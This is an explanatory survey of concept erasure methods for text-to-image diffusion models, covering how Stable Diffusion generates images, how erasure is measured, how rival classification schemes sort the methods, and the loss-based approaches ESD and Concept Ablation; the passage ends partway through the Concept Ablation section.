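# How concept erasure methods for neural networks are classified, and what the classes show about their trade-offs

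## What does it mean to erase a concept from a neural network?

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that change a trained neural network, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces or encodes a chosen concept. The concept can be an artist's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character, nudity or a kind of object. Most of the research deals with text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. It deals especially with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *VisualErase* (2026) gives a typical definition of erasure as removing a designated concept from a pretrained model while preserving the generation of other content. Much of the difficulty comes from having to preserve other content, since a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would have completely lost a concept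 such as a horse.

Developers want to erase concepts because of what models learn from their training data. Text-to-image models are trained on collections of captioned web images far too large to check by hand, and they can reproduce much of what those collections contain. *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* (Rombach, 2022) warns that the training collection for that widely used open model included adult material and was unfit for products without extra safety mechanisms. It also acknowledges that the model often treats white and western cultures as the default. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) lists sexual and violent images, copyrighted material and biased depictions of gender, race or age among the risks. This survey sorts erasure methods by how they compute the change, where in the model they make it and what they erase. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion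 Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that a prompt such as "art in the style of" followed by a name can produce a convincing imitation of a living painter. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) argues that creators should have the right to opt out at any time, which is hard to grant if every request means training the model again.

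Two older remedies are to filter the finished images and to retrain the model on cleaned data, and both have weaknesses. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier that Stability AI included with the software by default, but anyone with the code can switch it off. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 cleaned the training data and started over, which Gandikota and colleagues say took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Rombach gives the same figure for version 1, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude. The improvement was modest. On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate requests, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

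*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) distinguishes erasure from filtering because erasure intervenes in the generative process itself. But the distinction is loose, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) also counts systems that rewrite or reject a prompt before the image model receives it as erasure.

### Erasing a concept and removing training data

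Machine unlearning is an older field that began with a different aim, to remove the influence of one person's data from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Much of the field developed in response to the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data.

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes data unlearning, which means forgetting specific training examples, from concept unlearning, which means forgetting something more general, such as nudity or a painting style. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a person who requests the deletion of one photograph of their face, where the task is to cancel that photograph's effect on the model. Nobody can list the equivalent files for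 nudity or Van Gogh's style because, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, the model may have learned such a concept from a large and unknown part of its training set.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same divide as one between removal and suppression. Removal takes the effect of chosen training data out of the model, while suppression keeps chosen content out of its outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, train a new model on the rest, and still get pictures that resemble Spiderman, because generative models combine and extend what they have learned. By these definitions, concept erasure is mostly suppression, even when it permanently changes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A company that erases a person's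 face from an image model may therefore not have honoured a request to delete that person's photograph, though lawyers still dispute how Article 17 of the GDPR applies to models.

The two problems overlap. Kumari and colleagues use one method to erase both styles and individual memorised training images. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) treats data and concepts within a single mathematical framework, in which the new model must stay as close as possible to the old one while keeping a set distance from whatever it should forget.

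### From a prompt to a picture

Erasure methods differ largely in which part of the generation process they disturb, so it helps to follow one prompt, "a horse in a field", through Stable Diffusion version 1.4. The model's main parts are a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder.

The text encoder is a fixed, pretrained copy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are roughly words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding also depends on the words before it, so the one for "field" contains some information about "horse". The denoiser then receives the whole sequence of embeddings.

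Computing with full-size images would be slow, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained two networks, one to compress an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and one to restore it. In version 1, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, 48 times fewer numbers than the original. To make a new picture, the program fills such a grid with random noise and passes it to the denoiser.

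The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Its job is to predict the noise in a latent. During training, the developers take the latent $z$ of a real image, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the time step, and $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so that a late step is almost pure noise. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

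$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, $c$ for the embeddings of the image's caption, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ for the noise that the denoiser predicts. The notation $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ stands for the squared distance between the true and the predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise samples and time steps. The network learns to represent horses, even though no term in the loss is specific to them, because the word "horse" in a caption makes the noise easier to predict.

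The caption enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad Q = fW_Q,\quad K = cW_K,\quad V = cW_V$$

In this formula, $f$ holds the current image features, one row for each position in the picture, and $c$ holds the text embeddings, one row for each token. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn the image features into queries ($Q$) and the text embeddings into keys ($K$) and values ($V$). The layer computes scores by multiplying every query with every key (the $\top$ marks a transposed matrix) and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the length of a key, to keep the scores in a convenient range. The softmax converts the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to one. A position where the horse's back is forming may put most of its weight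 on the token "horse" and so receive mainly that token's value, while a position near the bottom edge may put more weight on "field".

Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act directly on the text, so they are an obvious place to cut the link between a word and its image. But concepts also reside in other parts of the network. Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one with the word "car" in the prompt and one without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word, but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, helped form the car in both cases.

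One more step strengthens the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a description, by dropping the description at random during training. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* gives the rate for version 1.4 as 10%. When generating, the program runs the denoiser both ways and combines the results:

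$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $s$ is the guidance scale and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the noise estimate the program uses. With $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Users normally set $s$ higher: at $s=7$ the estimate is seven times the prediction with the prompt minus six times the prediction without it. Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)$ times the first prediction minus $w$ times the second, which is equivalent, with $s=1+w$. Higher values of $s$ give images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

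The difference in square brackets matters most for erasure. It is the model's estimate of what "a horse in a field" adds to an unprompted picture. If the prompt is only "horse" and the sign is reversed, the same formula steers the picture away from horses. Gandikota and colleagues based their training method on this reversal.

The program subtracts some of the estimated noise, passes the cleaner latent back to the denoiser and repeats this, often about 50 times. The notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* implements the loop in a few lines of code. The image decoder, the second of the two compression networks, then expands the final latent into a full picture of a horse in a field.

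### Target, anchor and neighbour

If someone wants to erase horses from a model, horse is the target concept. The model must still generate something when a user types "a horse in a field", and Kumari and colleagues introduced the term anchor concept for the replacement. In their examples, "cat" replaces Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, and ordinary paintings replace those of Van Gogh. They recommend an anchor that is similar to the target or includes it, so "animal" might serve for horse. According to *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), the anchor should keep the context of the prompt and drop only the target's identity, so the field should stay. Other methods use the empty prompt as the anchor and leave the replacement open. The labels vary between papers, and Kim and Qi confusingly write $c_{\text{target}}$ for the anchor.

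Neighbour concepts are close in meaning to the target, but the model should retain them after the target is erased. Donkey is the standard example when the target is horse. Kumari and colleagues call neighbours "surrounding concepts" and check, for instance, that the model retains other cat breeds after Grumpy Cat is erased.

### What researchers measure

No single number can tell whether an erasure worked. The usual tests look like this when horse is the target:

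| Property | Example of a test | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure on direct prompts | "a horse in a field" | No horse |
| Leakage on indirect prompts | "a jockey at the racetrack" | No horse |
| Preservation of neighbours | "a donkey in a field" | A donkey |
| Preservation of unrelated concepts | "a castle on a hill" | A castle |
| Image quality | FID on everyday captions | Low |
| Text-image match | CLIP score on the same captions | High |
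| Cost | Computing time per concept and per image, extra memory | Low |

For the first row, researchers generate many images and let a classifier look for the target. Xie and colleagues and Kim and Qi define the "erasure success rate" (ESR) in the same way:

$$\mathrm{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(SD'(p_i)) = c_{\text{erase}}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $p_i$ is one of them, $SD'$ is the model after erasure, $f$ is now the classifier, and $c_{\text{erase}}$ is the target. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the classifier finds the target and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of images that still show the concept. If 8 out of 100 images contain a horse, the "success rate" for erasing horses is 8%, and lower is better despite the name. Many papers instead report an "unlearning accuracy", for which higher is better, so readers have to check which measure a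 table uses.

Direct prompts are the easiest test. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) adds indirect prompts, which never name the target but describe things that usually appear with it, such as jockeys, saddles and racetracks for a horse. If the model still produces horses, the concept has leaked. Deliberate attacks, in which an algorithm searches for a prompt that brings the concept back, are a harsher version of this test. Collateral damage is damage to concepts that should have survived, and reducing leakage can increase it. Averaged over five targets, a method called STEREO reached an unlearning accuracy of 99.8% and leaked on only 3.5% of indirect prompts, but it scored 18.0 out of 100 for preserving neighbouring concepts. SEOT, which alters the prompt's embeddings during generation, scored 85.1 on neighbours and leaked on 24.5% of indirect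 prompts. The neighbour scores need careful reading because the paper's neighbours include mare for horse and puppy for dog, and a user who wants no horses presumably wants no mares.

Tests on unrelated concepts often use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Two automatic scores dominate here. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, for example generated ones and real ones. An image-recognition network, Inception, turns each picture into a list of features, and the score measures how far apart the two sets lie:

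$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average features of each set, the $\Sigma$ terms describe how the features vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The result is zero when the two sets have identical statistics. The CLIP score is computed for one image at a time. CLIP converts the image and its prompt into vectors, and the score reflects the angle between them. A high score is good for ordinary captions but bad for prompts that name the target. Both scores are usually computed over thousands of everyday captions, few of which mention donkeys, so a model can lose donkeys entirely with little change in either score. Detecting such losses requires separate tests on neighbours.

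Erasure methods differ in how much computation they need, both to erase a concept and to run the model afterwards. Kumari and colleagues' method takes about five minutes per concept, and Gandikota and colleagues' takes 1,000 small training steps, both far less than a full training run. Methods that leave the weights unchanged may need no training, but they can make every image take longer to generate.

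Most published measurements were made on an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates Stable Diffusion's public release to 22 August 2022, when Stability AI recommended version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues used it in 2023, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 still uses it so that new results can be compared with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues ran all thirteen of their methods on version 1.4 but made only partial checks on two later models, SDXL and FLUX (which has a different architecture).

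## Which classification schemes exist, and where do they disagree?

Erasure methods differ in several ways at once, and researchers have grouped them by how they compute the change, which part of the model they alter, when they act and who applies them. The most detailed scheme comes from Xie and colleagues, whose survey covers methods proposed up to May 2025. Kim and Qi published a survey with a simpler scheme in February 2025, and several papers that introduce a new method or benchmark include their own schemes. The schemes agree about many methods, but each of the two surveys has classes that the other lacks, and a few methods are classified oddly.

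### The three-axis scheme

Xie and colleagues describe a method by its intervention level, its optimisation strategy and its semantic scope.

The intervention level is the part of the model on which a method acts. The survey separates the text encoder from the rest of the model, which it divides into the cross-attention layers and the U-Net. To erase horses, a text encoder method might change the embedding of "horse" before it reaches the denoiser. A cross-attention method might change the keys and values that the denoiser computes from that embedding, and a U-Net method might disable neurons that are active when the model generates a horse. According to the survey, changes near the prompt require little computing and transfer easily to other models, but a paraphrase may bypass them, and they have little effect on visual qualities that are hard to describe in words. Changes deep in the U-Net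 suppress a concept more strongly, but they require more computing and may need adjusting for each model. Cross-attention methods are easier to interpret, though their effects can vary between denoising steps.

A method's optimisation strategy is how it computes the change. Loss-based methods adjust weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, which can include terms that protect other concepts. Closed-form methods calculate new weights by solving an equation once, which is fast and reproducible, but they may adapt poorly to new prompts or concepts. Add-on modules leave the model's own weights fixed, so developers can remove them later, but they often slow generation or need supervised training. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring the erased concept back and trains the model to resist them. This makes the concept harder to recover, but training can become unstable.

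The semantic scope is what the designers want to erase. The simplest case is one named concept, such as Pikachu or Snoopy. Some methods erase many concepts, either together, which keeps the changes consistent, or one after another, which makes it easier to add targets later. Others erase implicit concepts, such as watermarks and QR codes, which appear in images even when nobody asks for them. A few deal with combinations of words that are harmless separately, such as "boys" and "beer", the survey's example.

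Scope describes the erasure task more than the method, and one method often fits several scope classes. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, used the same kind of add-on module to erase objects, styles, sexual content and memorised images. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, used one equation to erase anywhere from one artist to a thousand. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, treat scope as a trend in the field rather than a classification axis, with work moving from single concepts to many and from explicit concepts to implicit ones.

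### Other ways to divide the field

Kim and Qi classify methods in a tree, first by strategy and then by component, but not by what the methods erase. The strategies are fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), closed-form editing, and generation-time intervention, which Kim and Qi call inference-time intervention. Fine-tuning can change the denoiser or the text encoder. A retrained text encoder also works in other models that use the same encoder, but training it takes a large, carefully prepared dataset. Generation-time methods can change the guidance formula, edit the prompt's embeddings, or use a language model to rewrite or reject the prompt.

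The two surveys disagree about what counts as a strategy. Kim and Qi put add-on modules under fine-tuning, because the modules have to be trained. They discuss adversarial training separately, as a defence that can strengthen methods of different classes. Xie and colleagues have separate classes for add-on modules and adversarial training, but none for methods that intervene during generation, which they spread over their other classes. For example, they put several methods that adjust a prompt's embeddings without changing any weights under the text encoder. They put AdaVD, which projects the target concept out of the values in cross-attention, under closed-form edits.

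The missing class, generation-time intervention, matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) keeps it as a separate class and warns that users can bypass it by disabling the extra module. *GrOCE* (2025) similarly separates methods that edit weights from methods that manipulate text embeddings or attention maps without retraining. But it counts AdvUnlearn as working without retraining, although AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and Kim and Qi list it under fine-tuning.

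*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark published at the CVPR conference in 2026, divides the five methods it tests into two groups. Remapping methods change the cross-attention weights so that the target concept maps to an unrelated one. Optimisation-based methods erase the target through repeated fine-tuning.

Some schemes cover a wider range of methods. Lyu and colleagues sort methods by stage: filtering the training data, fine-tuning, guiding generation, and screening the finished images. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, use nearly the same four groups. The survey by Li, Li and colleagues sorts methods by who carries them out. Model providers perform "active" erasure, while image owners can perform "passive" erasure by adding tiny perturbations to their images before uploading them, so that models cannot learn from them. Lu, Wang and colleagues call this image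 cloaking and treat it as an alternative to concept erasure. Li, Xiong and colleagues, in *Beyond Text Prompts*, distinguish methods by whether their input is text alone or text with images. Methods can also be sorted by whether they aim to remove a concept or suppress it.

### Six methods under three schemes

Comparing how the schemes classify six methods shows how far they agree. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, is a training method based on reversed guidance. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a later method from the same research group that uses a single equation. MACE, by Lu and colleagues, erases up to 100 concepts. The semi-permeable membrane (SPM), by Lyu and colleagues, is an add-on module. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers images away from unsafe content as the model generates them. *SAeUron*, by Cywiński and Deja (2025), blocks features inside the denoiser.

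| Method | What it does | Xie and colleagues | Kim and Qi | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Trains the denoiser to steer away from the target | Loss-based; cross-attention or U-Net, depending on the variant | Fine-tuning; denoiser | Remapping |
| UCE | Solves an equation for new key and value weights | Closed-form; cross-attention | Closed-form; cross-attention | Remapping |
| MACE | Solves an equation, trains an adapter for each concept, then merges the adapters with a second equation | Closed-form; cross-attention | Closed-form; cross-attention | Remapping |
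| SPM | Trains a small module that acts mainly on relevant prompts | Loss-based and add-on; U-Net | Fine-tuning; denoiser | Optimisation |
| SLD | Changes the guidance formula during generation | Not listed | Generation-time; guidance | Not classified |
| SAeUron | Suppresses features in the denoiser during generation | Text encoder | Not listed | Not classified |

UCE is easy to classify, since both surveys put it in the same place and its designers would agree. MACE is harder because it both solves equations and trains adapters. It first solves an equation that removes traces of the target from the surrounding words. This step is needed because each word's embedding also reflects the words before it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE next trains a separate LoRA adapter for every target.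 LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. It then solves a second equation to merge all the adapters into a single set of weights, so no separate module remains when the model runs.

Both surveys classify MACE as closed-form, which describes two of its three steps. Lu and colleagues call it a fine-tuning framework, which describes the third. A reader who knows only the closed-form label would not expect MACE to need training images, but it uses eight generated images for each target.

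SPM fits even more classes. It is an add-on module trained on a loss, and a separate mechanism adjusts its strength during generation according to how closely the prompt matches the target. Xie and colleagues list it under both loss-based methods and add-on modules, as they do Receler, another trained module.

#### Remapping and optimisation

The benchmark's grouping has a different problem, which is that its classes can overlap. "Remapping" describes where the target concept ends up, while "optimisation" describes how a method computes the change. ESD fits both classes because it learns its remapping through training. *EMMA*'s supplement lists 200 training iterations for ESD and none for UCE, but it also describes ESD, UCE and MACE as if all three changed the cross-attention weights in closed form.

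The optimisation group is just as mixed. It contains Kumari and colleagues' concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to pay less attention to the target's tokens. But concept ablation also remaps its target to an anchor concept. Of the five methods, only Forget-Me-Not has no replacement concept, and only UCE involves no training. The ESD-u variant of ESD doesn't change the cross-attention weights, so it doesn't meet the benchmark's own definition of remapping. Wei and colleagues report that remapping methods perform better than optimisation-based ones, but because the groups are mixed, we can't tell from this comparison which property made the difference.

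#### Filters and SAeUron in the text encoder

Xie and colleagues classify two kinds of method under the text encoder that don't seem to belong there. One is the output filter. For example, the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion compares a finished image with the embeddings of forbidden concepts and blocks it if they are too similar. Xie and colleagues describe the text encoder as the earliest place to intervene, but they acknowledge that these filters work at the output level. They probably put them under the text encoder because the filters rely on CLIP embeddings, and one of them, Espresso, also fine-tunes the text encoder. If so, they classified filters by the network they use and most other methods by where they intervene.

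The other is SAeUron, and here the filing is simply a mistake. SAeUron relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Cywiński and Deja define it as follows:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

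The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turns the input $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the input from these features. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. To erase a concept, SAeUron finds the features that are active mainly when that concept is present and multiplies them by a negative number before rebuilding.

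The survey gives the same formula with a prompt embedding as the input. But in SAeUron, $\mathbf{x}$ comes from the output of a cross-attention block in the U-Net. That output is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, and the autoencoder processes one position at a time, at every denoising step. Cywiński and Deja state that they change neither the prompt embeddings nor the model's weights. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also describes methods of this type as acting on intermediate activations, the numbers that pass between layers. A better label for SAeUron would be an add-on module that intervenes in the U-Net during generation.

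The survey's description does fit Concept Steerers, which it groups with SAeUron. According to eval-learn's *Concept Steerers* documentation, the method applies its autoencoder to layer 9 of the CLIP text encoder. SAeUron also uses an autoencoder, but in a different part of the model.

### Are the axes independent?

In a figure, Xie and colleagues call their three axes orthogonal. This could mean that any class on one axis can be combined with any class on another or, more strongly, that knowing a method's class on one axis doesn't help predict its class on the others.

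ESD supports the weaker reading because its two variants apply the same strategy at different levels. Both use the same training loss, but ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u changes only the other weights in the U-Net. The survey also rates all twelve pairings of its three levels and four strategies for effectiveness and utility, as though each were a real option.

The stronger reading fails because scope influences level, and ESD is again a good example. Gandikota and colleagues choose the variant according to what they want to erase. They recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, because users normally ask for it by name. When they used ESD-u on Van Gogh, the style of other artists suffered too. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, since nude images can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

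Implicit concepts, which appear in images without being named in the prompt, narrow the choice of method further. If a model adds watermarks unasked, for example, a method that edits word embeddings has no embedding to change. Geom-Erasing instead uses a classifier to find the watermarks in training images, adds words for their location to the captions, and then trains the model.

A method's strategy also limits the level at which it can work. UCE can solve for new weights exactly because keys and values are simple products of a weight matrix and a text embedding. According to the UCE paper, the same approach works for any linear layer, but a U-Net as a whole is far from linear, so no comparable equation exists for making it predict different noise. Closed-form methods at that level have to target smaller pieces, for example by deleting individual neurons. Consistent with this, the survey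 lists eight closed-form methods under cross-attention and has a separate heading for add-on modules only under the U-Net.

Methods often combine classes from the strategy axis. RECE adds adversarial training to closed-form editing, Receler adds it to an add-on module, and AdvUnlearn adds it to a loss on the text encoder. Adversarial training therefore fits poorly as a separate class alongside the other three strategies, because it nearly always needs one of them to erase the concept.

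Each branch of Kim and Qi's tree can have its own components, so the tree involves no claim of independence. Guidance, for instance, appears only under generation-time intervention. However, the tree separates methods that have a lot in common. ESD-x and UCE both change the cross-attention weights, but they are on different main branches because ESD-x uses training while UCE solves an equation.

### What can a classification be used for?

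If the purpose of a classification is to describe methods, overlap between classes does little harm as long as a method can have several labels. For example, MACE can be clearly described as two closed-form edits in cross-attention with adapter training in between. Wrong labels are worse, because someone who looks for SAeUron's effect in the text encoder will not find it.

Which classes are useful depends on who is choosing a method. Lu and colleagues note that filters and guidance during generation work well as long as users can reach a model only through an online service. A company deciding whether to publish its weights therefore most needs the distinction that the three-axis scheme leaves out. An illustrator has no access to the model and can use only the "passive" methods, which protect pictures that are not yet online.

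Prediction demands the most from a classification scheme. Xie and colleagues write that deeper interventions are more robust, which treats the intervention level as a cause of robustness. Other researchers can test this claim, but a fair test needs methods that differ in only one respect. ESD-x and ESD-u come close, since they share a loss and differ in level. A comparison of UCE and SPM would be much harder to interpret, because they differ in strategy, in level and in whether anything remains active during generation. Misclassified methods also distort such tests. If SAeUron resists attacks, that would count under the survey's scheme as evidence for intervening in the text encoder, even though SAeUron doesn't intervene there.

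## How does training a model on a loss erase a concept?

Loss-based methods continue training a finished model with a new loss, which is small only when the model no longer responds to the target concept as it used to. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights until the model badly predicts the noise in pictures of the target. When Kumari and colleagues tried this on R2D2, the film robot, the model gradually produced noisier images and also got worse at drawing BB8, a similar robot. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that erasing airplanes from a small image model this way also made its pictures of other classes worse. A model can predict noise badly in many ways, and a reversed loss doesn't favour the ones that lead to a sensible picture. Practical methods therefore specify what the model should predict instead.

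### ESD and reversed guidance

Gandikota and colleagues derive the ESD loss from a description of the images they want. If the original model generates an image $x$ with probability $P_{\theta_0}(x)$, the edited model should generate it with probability

$$P_{\theta}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, $\theta$ the edited weights and $c$ the target concept. The denominator is the probability that the image shows the target, raised to a power $\eta$ that sets the strength of the erasure. If the target is horses, this probability is close to one for an image that clearly shows a horse and close to zero for an image without one, so the division makes images without horses relatively more likely.

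By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ equals $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. The next step is to substitute this, take logarithms and then take the gradient with respect to the image. The term $P(c)$ disappears because it is the same for every image:

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta}(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)-\eta\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)\big]$$

A denoiser's noise predictions are proportional to gradients of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the time step. The same arithmetic therefore gives a target for the noise prediction, which we can call $\epsilon^{*}$:

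$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

$$L_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon^{*}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The term in brackets is the same difference used in classifier-free guidance. To check that it contains the concept, Gandikota and colleagues amplified it tenfold and passed it through the image decoder. The resulting images showed recognisable styles and attributes of the concepts in the prompts.

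Suppose that one of the 16,384 numbers in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 model's prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.8 for "horse". The word adds 0.6, so with $\eta=1$ the training target for "horse" is $0.2-0.6=-0.4$. When a user generates a picture at a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is $0.2+7.5\times0.6=4.7$. If training reaches the target exactly and leaves the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged, the guided prediction becomes $0.2+7.5\times(-0.6)=-4.3$.

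| Model | Prediction for "horse" | Guided prediction at scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| ESD with $\eta=1$ | −0.4 | −4.3 |
| ESD with $\eta=3$ | −1.6 | −13.3 |
| Trained to match the empty prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trained to match an anchor that gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 |

Guidance thus amplifies the erasure as much as it used to amplify the concept of a horse. The fourth row shows a common misreading of ESD. Xie and colleagues give a shorter loss, in which the edited model matches a "concept-neutral reference model", and they describe ESD as reducing the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions. A model trained that way would only ignore the word "horse", whereas the loss in the ESD paper trains the model to steer the picture away from horses.

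Training requires the concept's name but no images. At each step, the model being trained partly denoises an image using the prompt "horse". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in this image twice, with and without the prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into $\epsilon^{*}$. It then adjusts the new model's weights to bring that model's prediction closer to $\epsilon^{*}$. *CRCE* (2025) calls this self-distillation because the training signal comes entirely from an earlier version of the same model.

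ESD worked well on the tasks it was designed for. On the I2P benchmark, it reduced the number of images flagged for nudity from 796 to 134. In a study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from a particular artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21 on average before erasure and 1.12 afterwards.

A higher strength $\eta$ erases more of the concept but does more damage to unrelated ones. With $\eta=1$, ESD removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With $\eta=10$, it removed only slightly more nudity cases, 92%, but lowered accuracy by 34%, almost five times as much.

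Two papers question ESD's training target, $\epsilon^{*}$. *All but One* (2023) notes that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated, which fits the formula, since $\epsilon^{*}$ specifies what to move away from but not what to move toward. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that negative guidance also limits how much nudity ESD can remove, because other methods that steer away from a concept stop improving at a similar level.

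### Why preservation needs its own term

The ESD loss contains only the target's prompt, so nothing in it keeps predictions for other prompts from changing. A training step that changes the prediction for "horse" will usually also change the one for "donkey", because both prompts run through the same weights. Gandikota and colleagues measured this effect by training ten models, each with one kind of object erased. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased objects and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn did the most damage, lowering accuracy on the other classes to 49.4%. The erasure was also uneven. The model trained to erase churches often still generated them, only without crosses, and the classifier recognised 54.2% of its churches.

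Most later methods add a second term to the loss. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the common pattern as follows, here with the latent and the time step left out:

$$L=\underbrace{\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{erasure}}+\lambda\underbrace{\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(n)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(n)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{preservation}}$$

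The first term makes the target $c$ behave like an anchor $a$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any change in the prediction for a concept $n$ that the model should retain. In the simplest version, $n$ is a neutral prompt such as "a photo", which protects donkeys only indirectly. CRCE instead adds separate terms for other names of the target, which should also be erased, and for concepts that the model should retain. The preservation term can only protect the concepts that developers include in it, so they have to decide which neighbours matter before training.

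### Concept Ablation and the choice of anchor

Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, appeared in the same month as ESD and answers the question that ESD leaves open. The user names an anchor, and training makes the images for the target prompt follow the same distribution as those for the anchor prompt. Kumari and colleagues measure the gap between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For diffusion models, reducing it amounts to matching noise predictions:

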